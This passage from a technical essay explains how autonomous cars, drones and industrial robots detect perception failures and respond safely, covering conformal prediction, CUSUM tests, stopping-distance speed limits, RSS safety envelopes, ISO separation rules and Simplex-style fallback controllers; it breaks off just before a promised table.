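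*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested several methods on varying mixtures of 26 kinds of data. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its coverage target on some mixtures, while all three proposed methods met it on every one. A separate method designed for the worst case also met the target on every mixture, but with far higher coverage than necessary.

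Adaptive conformal inference corrects itself during use. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives its update rule, in which αₜ is the failure rate the system currently aims for:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run target, γ sets how fast the rate adjusts, and errₜ is 1 if the last prediction failed and 0 if it succeeded. With α = 1 per cent and γ = 0.01, one failure cuts the current rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent, which makes the intervals much wider. Each success then adds 0.01 percentage points, so it takes 99 successes to return to 1 per cent.

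This works even when conditions shift, but it only reacts after a failure, and the system must be able to check whether each prediction was right. A car can measure the true distance to a parked van as it gets closer, but it may never detect a pedestrian whom it missed and narrowly passed.

### Weighing an error by its effect on the plan

The three-action calculation needs the probability of a collision, but most of these methods control the probability of a perception error. Task-aware risk estimation connects the two. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) built an estimator of this kind in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*:

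1. A monitor reports a perception failure. For instance, the radar found an obstacle that the software discarded because the camera didn't show it.
2. The software constructs an alternative scene that could be the true one, in this case with the obstacle included.
3. For both scenes, it samples 1,000 predicted outcomes of the car's current plan and gives each a danger score based on distances and relative speeds.
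4. It finds the danger level that 99 per cent of the outcomes in the perceived scene stay below. It then estimates how likely the alternative scene is to exceed that level when the perceived scene does not.
5. It raises an alarm if this probability is above 90 per cent, after allowing for sampling error.

If the car misses a vehicle that its planned path stays well clear of, the two scenes are about equally dangerous and there is no alarm. The same is true if it correctly detects a vehicle cutting in front of it and misjudges only the speed of a distant cyclist.

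The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate perception failures, 24 of which ended in a collision. They compared it with a simpler estimate of collision probability and with a worst-case method, which assumes that the car and the other road users steer towards each other. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Method | Collisions flagged (of 24) | False alarms (in 76 harmless scenarios) |
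|---|---|---|
| Task-aware estimate | 22 | 5 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 |
| Worst case | 23 | 71 |

The task-aware alarm came a mean of 4.7 seconds and a median of 3.0 seconds before the collision, and each estimate took about 0.3 seconds to compute. The large reduction in false alarms is convincing, but the detection rate is less certain, because 22 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from 73 to 99 per cent.

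The test also left out the hardest steps. Antonante and colleagues assumed that a monitor had already identified the failure, and they built the alternative scene by adding a little noise to the true one. On the road, the system would have to detect traces of the missed obstacle itself.

Perception failures cause only some collisions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined collisions caused by four driving planners. The planner had detected the other object in 71 to 85 per cent of them and missed it in 11 to 21 per cent. Most of these collisions therefore came from wrong predictions or bad plans, which a perception monitor would not catch.

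Better perception doesn't always lead to a better decision either. Pham and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, studied systems that can process a camera image a second time at higher resolution. In one set of 3,376 frames, the second pass changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273. Across several datasets and controllers, 34 to 62 per cent of the second passes that changed the quality of the decision made it worse. In one case, the second pass detected a bus that the first had missed, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard for no reason.

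These detectors had no extra training on driving scenes, and many of the errors came from estimating distance with a single camera, so a robotaxi would probably do better. In a larger test, taking a second look at every frame did not reliably improve braking. An ideal rule, with advance information about which second looks would help, removed 31 per cent of the braking loss by re-examining at most one frame in five. No real system has that information, but the result supports using extra computation where it could change the car's action.

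### Can anyone put a price on harm?

A common objection to this approach is that nobody can say how many delayed trips are as bad as one death. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of declining is hard to define when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error. Developers can avoid this comparison by setting a maximum error rate and declining as seldom as possible, or by setting the coverage and minimising errors.

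Franc and colleagues prove that both alternatives lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system refuses to decide when the expected loss from an error exceeds some threshold. A developer who sets the threshold at a 2 per cent chance of error treats one error as 50 times as bad as a refusal, whether or not anyone intended that.

A cut-off implies a weighting of missed objects against false alarms even if nobody chose that weighting, and it may be unreasonable. The detector software that Taylor and colleagues used has a default cut-off of 0.25. If its scores were well calibrated, this would treat a missed object as three times as bad as a false alarm. Many developers instead choose the cut-off that maximises the F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed objects and false alarms. Taylor and colleagues calculate that, for their detector, this treats a missed object as about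 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few people would defend if the object were a pedestrian.

So the objection doesn't remove the need to give harm a numerical weight, but it is right that mathematics can't determine the correct weight or who should set it. Passengers benefit when a car rarely stops, while people outside it bear much of the risk. A fixed limit on risk protects those people in a way that a weight does not, because no amount of saved time can justify exceeding it. Taylor and colleagues plan to combine the two, using a weight for ordinary trade-offs and a maximum miss rate that overrides it.

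Developers can also check whether changing the cost assigned to a collision would change the car's action in a given scene. In the three-action example, if a collision costs 1,000 units instead of 10,000, the thresholds for slowing and stopping rise tenfold, to 0.11 and 19 per cent. If it costs 100,000, they fall to 0.0011 and 0.19 per cent. The car should stop for the pedestrian with a 31 per cent risk of collision at all three costs. For the faint detection with a 1 per cent risk, it should slow down at the two lower costs and stop at the highest.

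## From single frames to a decision in time

A cost-based threshold turns one estimate into one action, but the software produces ten or more estimates a second from the camera's frames, and some are wrong. A car that reacted to every estimate would keep braking needlessly. The software therefore combines several frames before it acts, and the car keeps moving in the meantime.

### Several flags in a row

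The simplest filter acts only after a set number of flags in a row. The monitor described earlier has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at ten frames per second. If errors in different frames were independent, it would raise three false flags in a row only about every 14 minutes. Waiting for three flags adds at least two frames of delay, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. If the monitor flags only 80 per cent of bad frames, getting three flags in a row takes 4.8 frames on average.

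In practice, false flags come in runs. If each false flag has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the same filter removes only about a third of the false alarms, and the delay is no shorter.

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured this trade with a roof-mounted microphone array that listens for vehicles hidden behind a corner. They compared decision rules on 42 recordings of a hidden vehicle approaching and 41 without one:

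| Rule | False alarms per hour | Vehicles detected | Average warning before the vehicle came into view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published detector | 350 | 100% | 2.29 s |
| Same detector, sustained signal required | 185 | 88% | 1.88 s |
| Xu and Sankar's rule, strict setting | 107 | 88% | 1.69 s |
| Xu and Sankar's rule, lenient setting | 262 | 93% | 2.15 s |

Requiring a sustained signal nearly halved the false alarms, but it missed five of the 42 vehicles and shortened the warning by 0.4 seconds. The false-alarm rates are rough estimates, because the recordings without a vehicle totalled only six minutes. The listening car was also stationary. On recordings from a moving car, the strict setting detected only 29 per cent of the vehicles.

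Runs of missed detections matter even more than runs of false flags. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10 per cent of frames independently, 14 misses in a row are practically impossible. If the average miss rate is the same but each miss has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the chance that a given stretch of 14 frames is all misses is 2.5 per cent.

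The second assumption is closer to reality. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent did not further reduce collisions for a car following another vehicle. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

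Developers can set requirements for sequences of frames. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, requires that in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences the system miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame. Even if errors were independent between frames, a detector that misses 7 per cent of frames would exceed that limit in about 4 per cent of sequences, when only 1 per cent is allowed.

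### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving caution

Suppose a car enters a cautious mode when it estimates visibility at less than 40 metres. In patchy fog the estimate may hover between 39 and 41, making the car switch back and forth several times a second. Engineers call this chattering. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) lists two common remedies: waiting for several violations in a row or requiring a margin beyond the boundary.

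Hysteresis means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. The car might slow down as soon as visibility drops below 40 metres, but speed up again only after visibility has stayed above 50 metres for five seconds. It should be quicker to slow down than to speed up again because needless slowing does little harm, as the three-action example showed, while driving too fast into fog can do a great deal.

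Trackers apply the same idea to individual objects. The one in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) reports an object only after half a second and at least five detections, then keeps it for up to half a second without a new detection. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) counts detections over the last few cycles and uses a higher threshold to confirm an object than to delete it. Both trackers output only confirmed objects. A planner that also received unconfirmed objects could ease off the throttle during the first tracker's half-second wait, in which a car at 110 km/h covers 15 metres.

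### Adding up the evidence

A filter that needs three flags in a row ignores two flags, a clear frame and two more flags, although that pattern is suspicious. A sequential test keeps a running total instead. The classic one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(xₜ)/f(xₜ)])

Here f(xₜ) is the probability of the latest observation if nothing has failed, and g(xₜ) is its probability if something has. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b.

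If the monitor that flags 5 per cent of good frames also flags 60 per cent of bad ones, each flag adds ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48 to the total and each clear frame subtracts 0.87. With independent frames and an alarm threshold of b, the average time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ frames. At ten frames per second, setting b to 10.5 keeps false alarms to an average of no more than one an hour. Five flags in a row reach this threshold, and so do six flags with up to five clear frames among them. After a real failure, the total rises by an average of 1.14 per frame, so the alarm comes after roughly a second. Cutting false alarms tenfold means raising b by 2.3, which delays the alarm by only about two frames.

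Correlation between frames also undermines this trade-off. If a patch of glare causes five false flags in half a second, the test counts them as five independent pieces of evidence and raises an alarm.

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) applies CUSUM to errors in predicting where other road users will go. These errors switch between a low and a high regime. A regime tends to last on highways but changes often at busy junctions. A single model of normal errors has to cover both regimes, so Guo and Su's test estimates the current one and adjusts to it. In simulations with lasting regimes, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 time steps at a matched false-alarm level. The delay was also shorter when developers knew in advance how errors would be distributed after the change (8.2 steps, compared with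 12.4 when they did not). Guo and Su created the changes by disturbing recorded paths, so natural failures may take more or less time to detect.

Another kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, give each frame a tracking quality M between 0 and 1, set a minimum acceptable quality ε, and multiply:

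Xₜ = [1 + λ₁(ε − M₁)] × … × [1 + λₜ(ε − Mₜ)]

The factor λ sets how much each frame counts, and may depend only on earlier frames. As long as expected quality stays at or above ε, the chance that X ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 10 per cent, the test raises an alarm when X reaches 10. With ε = 0.55 and λ = 0.9, a drop in quality to 0.2 triggers the alarm after nine frames, but a drop to 0.45 triggers it only after 27.

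This guarantee doesn't require frames to be independent, because it concerns the expected quality given everything seen so far. But a half-second dip in expected quality counts as a real failure, even if the tracker recovers by itself. In tests on four video collections, false alarms stayed below 10 per cent, with average delays of 0.9 to 5.9 seconds. The longest delays came from videos of slow-moving objects, where quality declined gradually. These results relied on the true position of each object, which a moving machine doesn't have. Without it, the test has to use the tracker's own confidence, which in one video stayed high after the tracker had lost its target.

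Sequential tests suit lasting faults best. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) detected a changed camera angle in all 100 trials, after 21.8 time steps on average, with no false alarms in 100 trials without a change. A camera knocked out of position stays that way, so a delay of a few seconds may be acceptable, but it would not be when a child runs into the road.

A monitor can also model directly how danger persists. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, do this with a hidden Markov model, which describes how an unseen state, such as a vehicle's true position on a runway, changes from step to step. The monitor uses the whole sequence of observations to compute the probability of a collision within a set number of steps. The model's probabilities come from limited data, so Skurka and colleagues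 give each one a range and use the highest risk the ranges allow. In a simulation of two robots, an ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while theirs almost always overestimated it.

### The speed limit that perception imposes

How long a machine can afford to wait depends on its speed and on how far it can see reliably. A car can stop for a stationary obstacle only if its reaction distance and braking distance together fit within its range R of reliable detection:

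vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

The delay t is the time from when the obstacle comes within range to when the brakes take hold, including any time the software spends waiting for frames.

| Reliable range | Delay | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 40 m | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 12.9 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) |
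| 15 m (fog) | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) |
| 15 m (fog) | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) |

Waiting one more second for evidence, the same length as the pause built into Uber's software before the Tempe crash, requires driving 12 km/h slower on a clear road. Waiting the two extra frames that cut CUSUM's false alarms tenfold requires driving only about 2.5 km/h slower.

The range in the formula must be the distance at which detection becomes dependable, which can be much shorter than the distance of the first detection. In Vassilev and colleagues' simulation, detection of the stop sign behind the ambulance became dependable only at 13.5 metres. With their one-second delay and dry-road braking, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 31 km/h at that range, but the simulated car was travelling at 48 km/h.

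A car can also start slowing before it is sure. Suppose it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during the extra second and then brakes at 4 m/s² if the evidence holds up. Its highest safe speed for a 40-metre range is then 52 km/h instead of 46, which recovers half of the reduction caused by waiting. Weak evidence can therefore trigger a mild response while the software gathers enough to justify a strong one. If the flag proves false, the passengers notice a slight loss of speed.

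### Restricting the machine step by step

Graded restriction first removes the manoeuvres that need the most reliable perception, such as overtaking on a two-lane road. If overtaking takes eight seconds at 16 m/s and an oncoming car travels at the same speed, the two cars together cover 256 metres. A car that can see only 100 metres ahead should already have ruled out overtaking, even though the stopping formula still allows it to drive at almost 95 km/h.

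An autonomous system can slow down to compensate for a short sensing range or a slow decision, and leave wider margins when positions are uncertain. If the standard deviation of a cyclist's sideways position doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 metres, a margin of two standard deviations grows from 0.6 to 1.2 metres. If the lane has no room for that, the car has to stay behind the cyclist. A shorter route reduces the time spent driving with a known weakness, so a delivery robot with a dirty camera might finish its current job and skip the next. The system can also choose a route that relies less on the weak sensor. For example, a car with a blocked left camera could avoid turns across traffic from the left.

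### Safety envelopes that grow with uncertainty

A safety envelope is the space a vehicle keeps free around itself so that it can always respond in time. Many designs start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of formulas for safe distances. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts its rule for following another vehicle:

d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L) + Δ

The rule assumes that the car behind accelerates at ā during its response time ρ and then brakes at b, while the car in front, travelling at v_L, brakes at b_L. If both travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, ā = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and b_L = 8 m/s², the required gap without Δ is 22 metres. If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 4 m/s², the gap grows to 40 metres.

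The last term, Δ, is the allowance for poor perception. It grows with speed and with loss of visibility, slowly at first and then steeply. If it grew with the square of the visibility lost and reached 12 metres at total loss, a 30 per cent loss would add about one metre and a 90 per cent loss nearly ten.

In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) derive the size of a car's safety envelope from a chosen risk. Their rule limits the probability that the car keeps a smaller envelope than it would need with perfect knowledge. Suppose only the distance to the car in front is uncertain, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. A 1 per cent risk then requires 3.5 extra metres, and a 0.1 per cent risk requires 4.6. Real perception errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution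 predicts, so the second figure is probably too small. They tested their method in a simulated highway merge, where adjusting the risk level let them trade safety against performance.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a different extension of RSS for uncertainty about what an object is. The planner considers a set of possible scenes and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the set contains the true scene with 99 per cent probability, the chosen action is safe with at least that probability. If the set includes both "pedestrian" and "post" for an object, the planner could not pass close to it. Neither method protects someone the system has not considered, so the stopping-distance limit must apply even when the road appears empty.

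### Conditions that tolerate misperception

Planners also use yes-or-no conditions, such as "swerve only if something blocks the lane". Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception*, show that rewording a condition can make it more reliable without better sensors. In their example, a patch of road ahead consists of 15 grid cells, and any flat obstacle large enough to matter covers six of them. Perception reports 85 per cent of occupied cells correctly but also reports 20 per cent of empty cells as occupied. In a perfectly perceived world, "at least one cell is occupied" and "at least six cells are occupied" would mean the same thing. With imperfect perception they behave very differently:

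| Occupied cells required | False alarm on an empty road | Obstacle recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

The best version depends on what the condition permits. A condition that triggers a swerve should require many cells, because swerving for a false obstacle is dangerous. A condition that the oncoming lane is free should fail on much weaker evidence of a vehicle, because missing one could be fatal. Fränzle and Hein propose choosing the condition's wording automatically, so that dangerous errors stay below a set limit and the manoeuvre remains available as often as possible.

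Their figures assume that errors in different cells are independent, leaving correlated errors to future work. The assumption matters as much in space as in time. All six cells of an obstacle would be hidden about once in 88,000 cases if their errors were independent, but in 15 per cent of cases if the cells failed together because the obstacle was the same grey as the road.

### Speed and separation around industrial robots

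Factories apply the stopping-distance rule to robot arms. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, now incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work near people, according to Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to slow or stop so that the distance to a person never falls below a protective distance:

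S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for calculating a small arm's protective distance. A hand approaches at 0.8 m/s while the robot moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. In those 0.23 seconds, the hand can move 18 centimetres and the robot about 5. Adding 8 centimetres for intrusion and 4 for measurement errors gives a protective distance of about 35 centimetres. But the arm's perception updates only ten times a second, and an extra delay of 0.1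 seconds, the time between updates, would add 11 centimetres.

The same reasoning gives a speed limit for any measured distance d:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a the robot's deceleration and T its reaction time. Parma and colleagues used 1.6 m/s, 2.5 m/s² and 0.15 seconds, with C set to 0.25 metres. With these values, the robot may move at up to 1.4 m/s towards a person two metres away and 0.56 m/s towards a person one metre away. Within 0.49 metres of a person, it must stand still. Waiting for two more frames from a ten-frame-per-second camera would add 0.2 seconds to T and cut the limit at one metre to 0.19 m/s.

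Simpler installations approximate this curve with a straight line. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a warning field with a protective field inside it. The robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. Because the curve bends downwards, a straight line between two of its points lies below it, so the approximation errs towards caution.

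This caution slows the robot's work. In a simulation of more than four hours by Parma and colleagues, a robot that followed the standard speed limit averaged 15 per cent of its normal speed and completed 41 rounds of its task. Their first alternative used the person's measured acceleration to estimate how close the robot and the person would come during a stop, and let the robot move around the person. The robot then completed 994 rounds but strayed far from its planned path. A second version also adjusted the robot's speed and limited how far it could stray, which cut the average path error by 63 per cent.

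All these rules depend on the sensor finding the person. The standard's other common method, power and force limiting, doesn't require the person's location. It allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that a collision stays below set limits on force and energy.

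## Switching to a simpler controller

A vehicle that slows down or leaves wider margins is still controlled by its main software, and it can still crash if that software's picture of the road is badly wrong. Many designs therefore include a second controller, which does much less but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, and a switch that can hand control to it.

### The Simplex architecture

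In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published Simplex, the best-known design for switching to a simpler controller, as Crenshaw (2008) recounts in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it has three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous, and now also use it with neural networks. The Boeing 777 airliner similarly pairs a sophisticated primary flight controller with a secondary one derived from the older 747.

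*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the main one. A delivery robot that follows spoken instructions can have a backup that only brakes.

The switch also needs to check only that the backup could still keep the machine safe after the main controller's command. It doesn't have to judge whether the command is correct, which could be as hard as driving. It can therefore allow an odd command that passes the safety check, but must block one that fails, however sensible it looks.

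### Recoverable states

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. An admissible state is also recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Many admissible states are not recoverable.

Suppose the car from the first section has a backup that brakes as before, at 6 m/s² after half a second, and so needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the car is travelling at that speed 15 metres from a wall, its state is still admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but the backup can no longer prevent a crash. At 30 km/h and the same distance, the state is recoverable because the car needs only 10 metres to stop.

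The switch has to act before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the usual check, which assumes that the main controller stays in charge for one more control interval and the backup then takes over. Suppose the interval is 0.1 seconds and the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during it. The car would cover 1.4 metres, gain speed, and then need 23.9 metres to stop, so the switch must act when the wall is 25.3 metres away.

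A switch that waits for a fault to be confirmed can easily miss this point. Suppose a monitor first detects a possible fault when the wall is 25.5 metres away. The car stops 2.5 metres short of the wall if the backup takes over at once, but hits it at about 26 km/h if the switch first spends half a second confirming the fault.

The set of recoverable states also determines how freely the main controller can drive. Early Simplex designs approximated this set with an ellipsoid, which *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes as conservative. The backup could have handled many states outside the ellipsoid, so it took over more often than necessary. Computing in real time which states the machine can reach gives the main controller much more freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*,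 Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used several backup controllers for a mobile robot and constructed the safe region to suit the current situation. With a main controller trained by imitation learning, their design stayed safe when they injected faults.

All these checks require the wall's position. If the camera misses the wall, the switch calculates that the road is clear and keeps using the main controller. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, so perception failures require additional protection.

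### Planning an escape while perception still works

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, propose preparing the fallback in advance. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Their version works like this:

1. A neural network estimates the machine's full state from camera images. Other sensors provide a smaller set of dependable measurements, such as speed and tilt.
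2. The controller plans its normal path.
3. It also plans a fallback that uses only the dependable measurements and ends in a recovery region, where the machine can stay safe without the network. For a delivery drone, this could mean sitting on the ground in an open field.
4. The fallback has to work for every disturbance up to a stated size, such as a gust of wind, and every perception error up to a chosen limit.
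5. Both plans must begin with the same command, which the controller carries out.
6. If the monitor raises no alarm, the controller returns to step 1. If it does, the controller ignores the new estimate and follows the rest of the last fallback plan into the recovery region.

The normal plan and the escape plan share their first command, so the machine has already taken the first step of its escape route when the alarm comes. It can follow the rest of that route because the controller planned it while the position estimate was still good.

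In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a busy road. The drone slowed down and kept a landing on the near side within reach. It crossed only once it had a feasible path to a landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed came down on the unsafe strip. In another simulation, a drone lost its vision while landing. The new controller aborted the landing and flew away, while an ordinary controller that assumed perception was always reliable crashed.

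These drones had a perfect monitor. For a more realistic test, Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained its network on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In one set of 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and every aircraft ran off the runway. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it, badly if the image is unfamiliar.

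They set the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction. From each calibration run with a perception failure, they used only the first moment when the error exceeded the limit. This gives one value per run, so the correlation between neighbouring frames doesn't matter. With n such failures and a setting of δ, the chance of missing a new failure is at most δ + 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5 per cent therefore requires at least 19 recorded failures, and 1 per cent requires at least 99.

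After 100 calibration runs, Sinha and colleagues tested the system on 900 more in varied weather. The miss rate stayed within the limit at every setting, and the system raised almost no false alarms even at a limit of 5 per cent. With the limit at 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would have ended in failure if it had carried on.

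The results support the main idea, that a machine should keep an escape route open before anything goes wrong. But a 5 or 10 per cent chance of missing a failure is far too high for a robotaxi, and all the tests were simulations. The guarantee also requires the dependable measurements to be exactly right, a recovery region to be within reach at the start, and operating conditions to match those during calibration. The system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, even a false one.

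### A simple detector that checks a learned one

Another solution is to give the switch its own perception. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a learned object detector with a much simpler lidar algorithm. The lidar's stacked beams hit a flat road at increasing distances, and the algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle. It can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but the car can stop without that information.

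Because the algorithm uses only geometry, the researchers could calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the learned detector missed and the car could hit it before stopping, a safety layer applies the brakes.

The stopping formula from the previous section then gives a guaranteed safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, for obstacles at least 75 centimetres tall and braking at 7.5 m/s². That speed corresponds to a dependable range of about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar reached 100. The calculation allows 0.01 seconds for computing, but the researchers measured a worst case of nearly 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 63 km/h.

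Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. The algorithm found all 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, although 163 counted as found only after the researchers inspected them by hand, and they attributed most of these cases to inaccurate labels. Many of the 7,565 are the same object in successive frames, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be with 7,565 separate obstacles. The researchers also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Below the safe speed, a car whose learned detector had been blinded avoided collisions as well as one that braked from the start.

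In bad weather, the guarantee holds only at lower speeds. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The safe speed would be about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog, and the car would have to recognise the conditions to apply those limits. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was walking across the road, though the algorithm might well have detected her.

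A common objection to simple fallbacks is that they are too cautious, and the same group's later work supports it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, simulated obstacles that the learned software failed to detect, either in the car's lane or close to it in the next one. They compared the original design with a version in which the safety layer also uses the main software's lane markings:

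| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Trips completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex with lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Without lane data, the safety layer usually stopped the car for an obstacle it would have passed safely, whereas with lane data it mostly eased off the throttle. In a separate simulation, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the planner and gave it a chance to find a new path before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 trips, in some cases by changing lanes early enough.

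The difference is large, although each setting was tested in only ten runs. Much of the safety layer's caution evidently came from a lack of information, which designers can supply. But the safety layer then depends on the learned software again, and the researchers assumed that the lane markings were correct.

### Runtime assurance for aircraft

The standards organisation ASTM has a standard for this kind of design in aviation, written mainly for drones. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) covers aircraft containing functions, such as neural networks, that developers cannot certify by the usual methods. A safety monitor watches the uncertified function, and a switch can hand control to one or more recovery functions. An input manager checks incoming data before the monitor and recovery functions use them.

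The standard requires designers to work out where this protection exists:

coverage = (conditions in which some recovery function works) ∩ (conditions in which some monitor works)

Suppose a drone's parachute needs at least 30 metres of height to open, and its monitor works only up to 100 metres. The coverage is then 30 to 100 metres, and the operator is allowed to fly the drone only in that range. Below 30 metres the parachute couldn't help even if the monitor detected a fault, and above 100 metres nothing would trigger the parachute.

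The monitor's trigger threshold has to lie inside the safe limits, with enough room for the whole recovery. If a drone is sinking at 5 m/s, and detection, switching and the recovery manoeuvre together take 2.2 seconds, it may lose up to 11 metres, so the threshold must be at least 11 metres above the lowest safe height. The F3269 standard also advises designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. Unlike Sinha and colleagues' controller, an F3269 system may return control to the main function once that function is behaving acceptably again.

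The standard's worked example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, which the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters. The uncertified function is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes over and performs a predefined roll and pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021), then returns control when the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. The system can use a stored map because the ground doesn't move, but a car can't use one to locate pedestrians.

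The requirements for the backup are strict. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and recovery functions need the level of assurance required for the job of the function they protect. A recovery function may also accept only data that have passed the input manager's checks. These rules would be hard to meet with a backup that relies on a neural network to find a landing site. The paper's example of a cargo drone avoids the problem because its backup ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, which requires the drone's position but no view of the ground.

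### When one fault blinds both

Suppose a perception system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these mistakes. If the two fail independently, one dangerous mistake gets through every 20,000 hours. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the faults blind both, for example because mud covers a window that they share. The monitor catches none of these and 95 per cent of the rest, so the fraction that gets through is

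0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

That is one uncaught mistake in about 6,900 hours, nearly three times the rate with independent failures. The table gives the average number of hours between uncaught mistakes:

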